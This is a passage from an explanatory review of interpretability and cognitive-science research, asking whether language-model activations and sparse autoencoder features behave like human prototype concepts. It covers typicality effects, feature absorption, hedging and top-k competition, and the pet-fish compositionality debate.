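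Prototype theory also suggests comparing an item with the average of the category's members. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) did this for nine categories with at least 25 objects each in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. They multiplied each object's vector by the category average and correlated the results with human typicality norms, one category at a time. With vectors derived from text, which had a separate vector for each sense of a word, the median correlation was 0.52. Vectors derived from people's judgments about which photographs belong together did about as well, with a median of 0.55, but their correlations ranged from 0.69 for weapons to −0.14 for animals. A smaller set of text-based vectors had a median of −0.25.

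Shani and colleagues do not make entirely clear which comparison they made. They describe similarity to the category name in the text, but similarity to the centre of the category in the table captions. They also state in the captions that higher human scores mean less typical items, so a positive correlation would indicate disagreement unless they reversed the scale first.

Static vectors may put text-generating models at a further disadvantage. In the Llama models, the average item in this data is 2.2 tokens long, so its static vector averages the vectors of word fragments that the model has not yet combined. But Shani and colleagues report no relationship between the number of tokens and their results, and contextual vectors, which don't have this problem, did no better.

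The human ratings, too, reflect more than similarity. Hampton notes that Rosch asked for "goodness of example", which invites people to think about ideals. The ideal winter coat is very warm and very light, while the average one is neither. Familiarity also affects the ratings. Even a perfect measure of similarity would therefore not correlate perfectly with the ratings.

None of this fully explains the modern models' lower correlations, because Word2Vec and GloVe scored 0.32 to 0.44 on the same test, with the same pooling and the same human ratings. Either the vectors of large text-generating models contain less information about typicality, or cosine similarity is a particularly poor way to extract it from them, but we can't tell which from the correlations.

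### Sets of SAE features

One might hope that SAE features would do better than raw vectors, since researchers use them to break activations into interpretable parts. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the test to find out. They recorded which SAE features were active on each word in the sentence "This is a robin." and measured how much two words' sets of features, A and B, overlap:

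J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if "bird" and "robin" each activate 60 features and have 20 of them in common, the overlap is 20/100, or 0.2.

The feature sets recovered human categories somewhat less well than the raw vectors. For typicality, Bolik and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each category, and most fluctuated around zero. This makes it unlikely that pooling alone explains the weak results of Shani and colleagues. The overlap scores matched the model's cosine similarities better than they matched human judgments. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, but models with up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly similar trends.

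An overlap score is a limited test of typicality because it registers only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded strongly to the bridge and weakly to related landmarks, but an overlap score would count both responses the same way. Most of the features active on "robin" may also have nothing to do with being a bird. So even if overlap has almost no correlation with typicality, the strength of an individual "bird" feature might still correlate with it.

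Bolik and colleagues also found that the sets are unstable. They put up to five adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns, as in "yellow shovel". In the language models, typically between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun were no longer active on the same noun after the adjectives. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one would expect the features for "shovel" to stay active and some features for "yellow" to become active too. Sufficiently large SAEs behaved this way on artificial data built from known features.

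About 60% of the features missing in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer. On the noun itself, around 80% of these had an input close to zero rather than a strongly negative one, so they had faded out rather than been suppressed. Bolik and colleagues considered whether more specific features had replaced general ones, but SAEs designed to reduce this problem showed much the same losses.

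If adding "yellow" can switch off a fifth or more of a shovel's features, the overlap between two feature sets depends on much more than the category. It is unsurprising, then, that overlap doesn't capture the subtler difference between a robin and a penguin.

### Directions that match graded human judgments

Researchers usually read a concept from a model by projecting an activation onto a direction, not by measuring cosine similarity to a word or the overlap of feature sets. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method to distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday, respectively.

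They took pairs of sentences that differ in one of these respects, subtracted one sentence's activations at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences over the pairs. This is equivalent to subtracting the two averages, so the results are difference-in-means directions. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probability the model assigned to each sentence, and sometimes much better.

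The more interesting test concerned cases where people disagree. Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three directions, which gives three numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃, and fitted a formula to predict what share of people would call the event possible:

share who say "possible" = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + b)

Here g is the logistic function, which has almost the same S-shape as Φ. Apart from this, it is Hampton's threshold model, with the projections in place of similarity to a prototype. The researchers always left out the sentence they were trying to predict when they fitted the weights. These are some of the predictions from Gemma 2 9B, next to predictions that used only the probability of the sentence:

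| "Someone is about to…" | People who say it is possible | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions came from sentences that experts had sorted into clear-cut categories, but a disputed case like staying awake for five days still fell between the clear ones on them. Across three sets of human data, the directions predicted people's answers better than sentence probability or random directions did. Their weights were fitted using the human answers, but so were the weights for the random directions.

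This result shows that a direction of the kind interpretability researchers use can reflect a gradient also found in people's judgments. But the gradient is among cases whose membership is in doubt. Nobody doubts that a penguin is a bird, so we can't infer from this result whether a "bird" direction would give penguins a lower score than more typical birds.

### Typicality in what models write

Behavioural tests show more typicality than most tests on vectors, although the results depend on the task. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) found only modest effects in the models of the time. Heyman and Heyman (2024) found that ChatGPT's typicality ratings came close to human ones, with correlations of 0.60–0.64. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) review that work in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*.

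In a harder test, Pedrotti and colleagues had 365 Italian speakers list kinds of dogs, drinking glasses and other everyday things, covering 187 categories. For each category, they took the examples that came to mind most and least readily, and checked whether a model gave the first a higher probability in a sentence of the form "X is a type of Y". Guessing would score 50%. Eight models scored between 42% and 73%, depending on the model and on how many examples people had produced for the category. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with 61–73%.

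Given up to ten examples of a category, the same models picked the right category out of 187 between 84% and 98% of the time. Shani and colleagues found the same contrast in vectors, which captured categories well but typicality poorly. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated here because the Italian names often contain the answer. For instance, a Christmas tree is an "abete di Natale", or Christmas fir.

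Models show a very steep typicality gradient when they have to produce an example. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, up to eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees they named, whereas only 31% of American students who listed trees in an earlier study put oak first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. The models' most common answer had an average share of 69%, compared with 36% for people's.

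Word frequency doesn't explain this. If models had picked among the answers in proportion to how common each word is, the favourites would have had an average share of 12% across all the categories instead of 63%. The preference also doesn't come entirely from the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant. Parikh gave four models that had not yet gone through those stages a choice of about six popular answers per category. They already ranked the eventual favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

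However, the models' most common answers often differ from people's. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the top answers of models and people matched in only 5 of 14 categories. Models also almost never gave some common human answers. For example, 14% of people named an orange first when listing fruit, but only 3 of 828 answers from models were "orange".

Naming an example also differs from judging typicality. In a 1997 experiment by Hampton, people decided as quickly as possible whether items belonged to a category. Their speed depended both on how typical an item was and on how readily people think of it when listing the category's members, but their yes-or-no answers depended only on typicality. Parikh's results, and to a large extent those of Pedrotti and colleagues, concern which members models name most readily. They show that models strongly favor some members of a category, but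 not that models treat the less favored ones as doubtful members.

### What is left of the prediction

The evidence isn't enough to conclude that models represent membership and ignore typicality, as if they had Osherson and Smith's core without the identifying features. Finding categories is an easier task, since a robin differs from a chair in far more ways than it differs from a penguin. A measure could be too noisy to rank birds by typicality and still be accurate enough to tell birds from furniture.

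The clusters aren't a strict test of membership either. In the human data, a category includes every item people were asked to rate for it, even items that don't belong. Rosch's 1973 list for "bird" includes the bat, so a model that correctly grouped the bat with other mammals would score lower.

Still, the results moderately weaken the prediction about penguins and robins, since there is little sign so far that the activations of large language models place atypical members closer to the boundary. The results fit the proposal by Liu and colleagues, that activations track how certain the text makes it that a concept applies, somewhat better than they fit the typicality axes of Saxe and colleagues. The gradient is clear for staying awake for five days, where people are unsure, but faint among items most of which clearly belong to their category. However, these two results come from different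 methods, and none of the studies projected penguins and robins onto a "bird" direction.

The results still support the other part of the prediction, that units miss some clear members and accept some non-members. An AMI of 0.55 is far from perfect agreement, so many items end up in the wrong group. If those errors have little to do with human typicality, they are harder to anticipate. A researcher testing a "bird" unit would naturally check penguins and ostriches, but the unit might instead fail on an ordinary bird. Finding such failures requires measuring the unit's sensitivity on a broad sample of birds.

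## Do units miss members of the category they are named for?

SAE features miss members of their categories, including passages that people can't tell apart from the ones that activate the features. The best-understood cause is *absorption*, in which a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one does. Absorption isn't directly related to typicality, and it may affect familiar members such as dogs more than obscure ones.

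### What activating examples leave out

Reading the passages that activate a feature doesn't show what the feature misses. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a feature is active on 300 of them and on nothing else. Every activating passage is a harmful request, so "harmful requests" looks like a perfect label, just as it would if the feature were active on all 1,000. Reading more activating passages doesn't help, because the 700 missed requests are never among them.

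To find misses, one needs relevant texts that the feature didn't select. Most earlier studies started from the label and generated or searched for text that fit it. If the feature then stayed silent, it was unclear whether the feature was unreliable or the label too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label:

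1. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages that activate the feature, ten of which are the strongest. They cut each passage down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
2. They show these passages to GPT-4.1 mini and ask for ten new texts that share what the passages have in common and vary in the same ways. For a feature that responds to watermelons, the new texts might mention a sorbet recipe or an eating contest.
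3. They run the new texts through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of them that activate it.

They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well on sensitivity. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Across all the features tested, interpretability and sensitivity correlated at only 0.24, so a label that predicts a feature's activity well is weak evidence that the feature covers its category.

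Badly written texts from GPT-4.1 mini are unlikely to explain most of the misses. Annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating passages without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. They called only one of the 62 missed texts unrelated. However, the sample is small, and at least one annotator was also an author. Of the eight features that had clear labels and a sensitivity of zero, three may have failed because the new texts opened with the key word, which left the model no earlier context.

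The 6% figure applies only to 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 activating passages in the 2 million tokens, and features that failed to activate on more than a tenth of their own shortened passages. The remaining features are fairly common and need little context, so the figure could be higher or lower for rarer or more context-dependent ones.

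Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity, averaging 0.85–0.87 for SAEs with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000. The trend held after correcting for how often features are active, and it appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. However, the filter removed 51% of features from the narrower SAEs and 79% from the widest, so the difference in sensitivity between them is unknown when all features are included.

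The method also can't show how often features miss atypical members, because it only detects misses on texts that resemble those the feature already responds to. If a "bird" feature responded only to songbirds, GPT-4.1 mini would be given texts about songbirds and generate more of them, and the feature could get a perfect score while missing every penguin. The test still shows that features miss some texts that aren't atypical.

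### Why a sparsity penalty rewards silence

Absorption explains how this can happen. Suppose that a model represents a dog by adding a dog direction to a general animal direction, and that an SAE has one feature for each. In a sample of 100 animals, 20 are dogs. The SAE can rebuild all 100 activations perfectly in two ways:

| | Active on a dog | Active on another animal | Total activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
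| Without absorption | animal, dog | animal | 20 × 2 + 80 × 1 = 120 |
| With absorption | dog | animal | 20 × 1 + 80 × 1 = 100 |

In the second arrangement, the dog feature's reconstruction direction is "animal + dog", so the animal feature isn't needed on dogs. SAE training favours this arrangement because it penalises activity, and here fewer features are active with no loss in reconstruction. The animal feature still looks like an animal feature, because everything that activates it is an animal.

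Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that the penalty rewards it in a simple case. They let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

- the animal feature detects: animal − δ · dog
- the dog feature rebuilds: dog + δ · animal

If the two directions are at right angles and have length 1, the animal feature's activity on a dog is 1 − δ and the dog feature's is 1. The average penalty is then

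p(dog) · (2 − δ) + p(other animal)

which falls steadily as δ rises. The saving is proportional to p(dog), the frequency of dogs, so it is larger for common members of a category.

The proof has a small gap. Its penalty counts only how active the features are, so the dog feature's reconstruction direction can get longer without raising the penalty. Templeton and colleagues' penalty multiplies each feature's activity by the length of its reconstruction direction. Under that penalty, the total for a dog is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 without absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption. Absorption therefore still lowers the penalty, but by less than in the proof.

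Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with known directions. The SAE recovered each direction when they occurred independently. But when one direction occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general direction into the feature for the specific one, even though it had enough features for both. The same happened in a variant of the top-k SAE, which has no activity penalty but limits how many features can be active. Absorption improves the reconstruction there because it lets other features be active instead.

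Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general direction varied slightly, its feature's activity was typically 1.00 if the general direction occurred alone and about 0.22 if the specific one was also present. In the example, the animal feature would respond strongly to most animals and weakly to dogs. Someone who measured typicality by the strength of the response would conclude that dogs are poor examples of animals.

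### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues tested real models on a category with clear membership, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. They then looked for the SAE feature closest in direction to each probe.

None of the SAEs matched the probes. When few features were active per token, the letter features rarely responded to the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. With more features active, they missed fewer of the right words but responded to more wrong ones.

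In one SAE, a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S was active on most such words but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. That feature pointed about a fifth as much in the S direction as the main S feature, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S".

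The model also used this contribution. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, setting that feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues took words that a probe classified correctly but that activated none of the features for that letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than any other feature. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

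Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The rate rose with both width and sparsity and varied widely between letters. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. It also can't be measured beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that a later benchmark removed this layer restriction by measuring how much each feature contributes to the probe's direction, without intervening on the model.

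Having several features for one category isn't necessarily a problem. One SAE had separate features for words starting with "L" and with "l", and a researcher could easily find both and combine them. In absorption, however, the exceptions are scattered among features for individual words, and a researcher can't tell from the general feature which words they are.

This is strong evidence that absorption happens, but it all comes from spelling. It is still unknown whether "animal" features fail to activate on dogs as often as "S" features fail to activate on particular words.

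### Too few features

Absorption gets worse with width, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrower SAEs have a different problem, which it calls hedging. If an SAE has no room for a dog feature, pointing its animal feature slightly towards dogs can reduce the reconstruction error.

In the simplest example, the SAE has a single feature, and the specific direction is present in a fifth of the cases where the general one is. The learned feature contains about a quarter as much of the specific direction as of the general one. Such an "animal" feature would respond to a dog about 1.25 times as strongly as to other animals.

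So hedging can produce something that looks like a typicality effect, while partial absorption produces the reverse. An example in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes the connection with prototypes even closer. It represents a pet cat as "pet + cat" and a pet dog as "pet + dog", and varies the number of features:

| Number of features | What they represent | Is any feature active on both animals? |
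| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog (rescaled) | yes |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | no |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | yes |

The single feature points in exactly the direction of the average of the two animals, so it is a prototype in the sense of a difference-in-means direction's first term. If cats were more common than dogs in the data, the best single direction would tilt towards cats. With two features, no general "pet" feature exists, and with three it comes back. Whether a researcher finds a unit for pets can therefore depend on the size of the SAE, even when the model's activations stay the same. (The third row isn't guaranteed, since a sparsity penalty can cause absorption even when there is room for every direction.)

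Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real models by adding 64 features to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and continuing the training. If an old feature's direction included part of a missing feature's direction, it should lose that part once an added feature represents the missing one. They compared the change in the old features with what random directions would give. Hedging was much more severe in SAEs with about 4,000 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

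*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a design meant to keep general features intact. A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild each activation using only its first few features, then using a larger set that includes them, and so on. The first set has to work without a dog feature that comes later, so a general feature in that set has to respond to dogs. But the first set is effectively a very narrow SAE, so it suffers from hedging.

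Giving the smaller sets somewhat less weight in training improved several benchmark scores, because the two errors partly cancel. Hedging adds some of the dog direction to the animal feature, and absorption subtracts some. But no single weighting cancels them for every category. In tests by Tian and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs also lost sensitivity as they got wider, which suggests that absorption isn't the only reason wider SAEs do worse.

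### Competition for a place

Top-k SAEs can also miss category members because, as Bolik and colleagues point out, once k features are active, a new one can enter the set only by displacing another. Whether a feature activates may therefore depend on what else is in the text.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well features survive this competition. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short passages and checked whether the features active on the original were still active on the paraphrase. Their main experiments used SAEs trained on GPT-2, with three widths and three values of k.

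For features classed as rare, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 with k = 32 to 0.497 with k = 128, even though a larger k lets more features be active. Changing width alone made little difference. In the main comparison, which raised width and k together, the sensitivity of common features fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

This seems to be because scores are closer together further down the ranking. The last feature included was almost tied with the next one in about 10% of passages with k = 32, and in 54% with k = 128. A small change in wording can then reverse their order. The features closest to the cutoff disappeared from 94% of paraphrases, and those furthest above it from 0.6%.

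Huang and colleagues use this to design a repair. During training, they also show the SAE pairs of originals and paraphrases. For each feature i that is active on the original, they add the penalty

λ · max(0, γ − (aᵢ − B))

where aᵢ is the feature's score on the paraphrase, B is a kind of average of the eight scores just below the cutoff, γ is a small safety margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once the feature is safely ahead of these competitors.

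On new passages, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555, with about 1% more reconstruction error, but the repaired features still failed to activate on over 40% of paraphrases. Simply forcing a wider gap at the cutoff quadrupled the error and reduced sensitivity on the original test passages. The repair helped less in other models, raising sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and making essentially no difference in Gemma 2 9B.

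These results need some caution. The SAEs learned to reconstruct single-token activations, but Huang and colleagues tested them on the average activation over a passage, which is not how researchers normally use them. Tian and colleagues instead found higher sensitivity when more features were active. Both results could be right, since the two studies tested different kinds of features and texts, but it is too early to conclude that a large k generally makes features less reliable. A paraphrase can also remove the word that a feature detects, in which case the feature should not activate.

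### Are the missed members the atypical ones?

If units worked like prototypes, a "bird" feature should mostly miss atypical birds. The instability near the top-k cutoff is the closest match so far. It resembles people changing their minds about borderline items, which prototype theory attributes to scores near a threshold. But a bird feature might score near the cutoff either because the bird is atypical or because the passage is mostly about something else, and Huang and colleagues didn't test which.

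Absorption suggests a different pattern, because a member can only absorb the general feature if it has its own feature, and an SAE is more likely to learn features for common things. "Short" is a common word and not obviously a poor example of a word starting with S. Wider SAEs also learn features for rarer things, so the absorbed members should include more obscure ones as width increases.

Penguins can't settle the matter, because they are atypical birds but also common enough in text that a large SAE may well have a penguin feature. A better test would vary typicality separately from whether the SAE has a feature for the bird. Suppose that it has features for robins and penguins but not for wrens or rheas (large flightless birds from South America):

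| Bird | Typical? | Own feature? | If atypicality causes misses | If absorption causes misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| robin | yes | yes | active | silent or weak |
| penguin | no | yes | silent or weak | silent or weak |
| wren | yes | no | active | active |
| rhea | no | no | silent or weak | active |

Robins and rheas are the informative cases. It would also help to check how strong the bird direction is in the activation when the bird feature is inactive. In absorption, the direction is still present, so a good probe detects it, and a more specific feature supplies it in the reconstruction. If the feature is inactive because the bird is atypical, the direction itself should be weak, and the probe should also give the bird a low score.

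This second check is essential under a looser definition of absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a general feature failing to activate on part of a more specific concept. By that definition, a bird feature that missed penguins only because they are atypical would also count as absorption.

Nobody seems to have run such a test. The first-letter experiments include the check on the probe and the specific feature, but their category has no obvious typicality gradient. Tian and colleagues didn't sort their misses by cause, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether the features that drop out correspond to concepts people would recognise. Bolik and colleagues compared whole sets of features with typicality ratings, but didn't check whether a category's own feature failed to activate.

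Researchers could test this with existing tools by combining the method of Chanin and colleagues with Rosch's typicality ratings and repeating the test at several SAE widths. If absorption is responsible, the bird feature should start to miss robins at about the width where a robin feature appears. Artificial data could provide a cleaner test. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) builds activations from 16,384 known directions, many of them in hierarchies, and measures how often each SAE feature is active when its matching direction is present. It counts each direction as either present or absent, so a researcher would have to add members that have only a weak version of the general direction to represent atypical birds such as penguins.

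## Why do prototypes fail to combine, and what do their defenders reply?

Prototypes fail to combine because how typical something is as a pet and as a fish doesn't determine how typical it is as a pet fish. Some philosophers conclude that concepts can't be prototypes, since people combine concepts all the time. Defenders reply that when people combine concepts, they break the rules of logic in much the way one would expect if they were pooling prototypes.

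### The goldfish problem

An obvious way to combine graded concepts comes from fuzzy set theory, in which an item belongs to a category to some degree m between 0 and 1. Its standard rule for "and" takes the lower of the two degrees:

m(A and B) = min(m(A), m(B))

This makes sense as logic, because "it is a pet and a fish" shouldn't be truer than "it is a fish". But Osherson and Smith pointed out in 1981 that typicality behaves differently. A goldfish is a mediocre example of a pet and of a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. Coecke and Lewis (2015) illustrate this in *A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon* with a goldfish that scores 0.5 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish. The rule can't give it more than 0.5 as a pet fish. Averaging the pet and fish scores also gives 0.5, and multiplying them gives 0.25.

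No other formula that uses only the two scores will work either. Osherson and Smith showed this with a shape halfway between a circle and a square, which is an equally good example of each. It is a much better example of a round square than of a round circle. But its scores for "circle" and "square" are the same, so any such formula must give both phrases the same score.

*Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012) therefore distinguishes two ways to work out how typical an item is of a combined concept. The *extensional* route calculates this from how typical the item is of each of the two concepts, and it fails. The *intensional* route first combines the properties of pets and of fish into a new prototype for "pet fish", then compares the goldfish with that prototype.

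The goldfish is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. Storms, De Boeck and colleagues (1998), in *Not guppies, nor goldfish, but tumble dryers, Noriega*, found that the usual examples don't show the effect. Many other items do, so the problem is real.

### Fodor and Lepore's argument

The philosophers Fodor and Lepore (1996), in *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, turn the problem into an argument against prototype theory as a whole:

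1. Thought is productive. People can think indefinitely many thoughts they have never had before, and someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. To explain this, concepts must be compositional, meaning that the contents of the parts and the way they fit together completely determine the content of the whole.
3. Prototypes aren't compositional. The prototypes of "pet" and "fish" don't determine the prototype of "pet fish".
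4. So concepts aren't prototypes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Fodor and Lepore think that concepts don't have a statistical structure, and that this is about as certain as a claim in cognitive science can be.

They also argue that many complex concepts have no prototype at all. For example, there is no typical thing that isn't a cat. This second argument is weaker because a prototype isn't a best example. A person could judge "not a cat" by how little something resembles the cat prototype. Hampton and Jönsson suggest that, on that measure, a theorem is a better example of a non-cat than a dog is.

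Kamp and Partee, who study the semantics of natural language, were more hopeful in 1995. Fodor and Lepore describe them as accepting that prototypes probably can't fully explain how concepts combine, but regarding the failures as relatively exotic. Many of the failures involve things like context, which is difficult for any theory of meaning to handle. Kamp and Partee expect a richer theory to treat prototypes as one of several properties of concepts that together explain how concepts combine.

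Kamp and Partee blame many of the difficulties on fuzzy logic. Under the lower-of-two rule, something that is 0.5 an apple is also 0.5 "an apple that is not an apple", although nothing could be one. They consider all the acceptable ways to draw a sharp boundary around "apple", and treat an item's degree of membership as the share of boundaries that include it. No boundary both includes and excludes the same item, so "an apple that is not an apple" now scores 0. The goldfish problem remains, because every way of drawing the boundaries that makes a goldfish a pet fish also makes it a fish, so its score as a pet fish still can't be higher than its score as a fish. Kamp and Partee also let context adjust the boundaries, but according to Coecke and Lewis their model still doesn't account for pet fish.

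### People break the rule too

One response to the goldfish example, which Osherson and Smith adopted, is to separate typicality from membership. On their view, the typicality of a pet fish may depend on a new prototype, but membership follows logic, so a pet fish must be both a pet and a fish.

Hampton tested whether people's judgments of membership follow logic. He gave 36 people a list of 43 recreational activities and asked which were sports and which were games. Four weeks later, the same people decided which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". Logically, they should have accepted only the activities they had earlier called both sports and games.

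Participants accepted 25% of the games they had said were not sports, and 54% of the sports they had said were not games. This is *overextension*: accepting an item under "A that is B" after denying that it is an A or that it is a B. For example, some people deny that chess is a sport but accept it as a sport which is also a game.

People made the opposite mistake less often, rejecting only 11% of the activities that they had earlier put in both categories. If they had just changed their minds in the meantime, the two mistakes should have been about equally common. To check whether people were trying to say "yes" to about half the list, Hampton added items so that half of the answers should have been "yes" anyway. Overextension of the original items didn't change.

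The errors are also quite predictable. In six further pairs of categories, including pets that are birds, Hampton predicted the average membership rating c in the combination from the average ratings a and b in its parts:

c = β₀ + β₁a + β₂b + β₃ab

This explained 93% of the variance on average. But the weights β differed between the two concepts and depended on word order, so "weapons which are tools" doesn't pick out quite the same things as "tools which are weapons". Hampton and Jönsson report that the concept in the relative clause tends to get more weight.

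Verbs show the same effect. Jönsson (2015), in *Overextension in Verb Conjunctions*, showed people videos of an actor doing two things at once, one typically and the other atypically. For one video, everyone agreed that the man was smoking and 39% agreed that he was walking, yet 70% agreed that he was smoking and walking. If people followed the logical rule, at most 39% would have agreed that he was doing both. The 70% is almost exactly the average of the other two figures, 69.5%.

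Overextension also occurs with "or" and "not". In one of Hampton's studies, nobody called a mushroom a fruit and half the people called it a vegetable, but 90% said that it was either a fruit or a vegetable. People rarely classify a horse as a vehicle, but they often classify it as "a vehicle that is not a machine".

Someone who thinks people do follow logic could say that "sport" changes its meaning in the longer phrase. Perhaps people apply a looser standard when choosing among games, and chess is fairly sporty for a game. This would remove the contradiction, and it may explain some of the results.

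It has more trouble with Hampton's 1996 experiment with cartoon faces. The critical faces were clearly adults or clearly children, but not clearly happy or unhappy. People were more likely to accept an adult face as a "happy adult" if it looked like a more typical adult. A looser standard for happiness among adults should help all the adult faces, however typical they looked, but this result suggests that looking very adult compensates for looking only doubtfully happy.

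This is strong evidence against the view that membership follows logic while only typicality depends on prototypes, at least for vague categories. It is weaker evidence against Fodor and Lepore, because they want to explain how people can understand new combinations at all, and people could have that ability and still make mistakes when applying it. People also recognise the logical rule when they think about it, since it sounds wrong to say that chess is a sport that is also a game but isn't a sport.

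Hampton and Jönsson offer two explanations for this. People may respond to the form of the sentence, just as anyone, without knowing either word, can see that "a flug which is also a loki" must be a flug. Or they may have two ways to combine the same prototypes, one that follows logic and keeps them separate, and one that blends them.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A theory of how prototypes blend has to explain what happens inside them. *Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) offers one of the most precise proposals. Osherson had also helped to raise the goldfish problem. The proposal covers adjective-noun phrases, such as "red apple", and predicts typicality but not membership.

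Their prototypes have attributes, such as colour, and each attribute has a weight for how well it distinguishes the category from others. Votes show how strongly people associate each value, such as red or green, with the category. Here is their illustration for "apple":

| Attribute | Weight | Votes in the "apple" prototype | Votes for a particular red apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| colour | 1 | red 25, green 5 | red 30 |
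| shape | 0.5 | round 15, cylindrical 5 | round 20 |
| texture | 0.25 | smooth 25, rough 5 | smooth 30 |

To score the red apple, take the votes that it shares with the prototype on each attribute, subtract the votes that only one of them has, and multiply by the weight:

1 × (25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5 × (15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25 × (25 − 5 − 5) = 21.25

The adjective "red" then selects the colour attribute, moves all of its votes to red, and raises its weight, which Smith and colleagues double in this example. This is *selective modification*. The colour term becomes 2 × 30 = 60 and the other terms stay the same, so the apple now scores 66.25. These are the rounded scores for this apple and for a brown one that is otherwise identical:

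| | As an "apple" | As a "red apple" | As a "brown apple" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| Brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

Each apple fits the phrase that describes it better than it fits "apple", just as a goldfish fits "pet fish" better than it fits "fish". The improvement is larger for the brown apple (120) than for the red one (45), which agrees with people's typicality ratings.

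To test the model, Smith and colleagues had 60 students list the properties of various fruits and vegetables, and used the lists to set the votes and weights. A separate group rated how typical each item was. For phrases such as "red vegetable" and "long vegetable", the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.88 on average. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", but few of the fruits on the list were white or long, so there was little variation to predict. The fit also depended on how much the adjective multiplies its attribute's weight. The best multipliers were about 8 for vegetables and 4 for fruit, compared with 2 in the illustration.

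Premise 3 of Fodor and Lepore's argument looks too strong for simple phrases like "red apple". The prototype of "apple" and the adjective "red" together determine a new prototype without general knowledge, and that prototype predicts people's ratings reasonably well.

The method doesn't extend far. Brown apples are also more shrivelled and less sweet than red ones, but the model changes only their colour. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and discuss a similar result from Medin and Shoben, who found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. Adjectives like "fake" are even harder to handle, because a fake apple keeps the colour and shape of an apple but loses its taste and origin. "Pet" poses a similar problem because being a pet isn't a value of a single attribute that fish have.

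### Pooling two prototypes

Hampton's *composite prototype model* treats both concepts as full prototypes, and it covers membership as well as typicality. Jönsson and Hampton (2007), in *On prototypes as defaults*, describe it in six steps:

1. Pool the properties of both concepts.
2. If a property is necessary for either concept, make it necessary for the combination. Fish must have gills, so pet fish must too.
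3. Give each of the other properties the average of its two weights, with a weight of zero where a concept lacks it.
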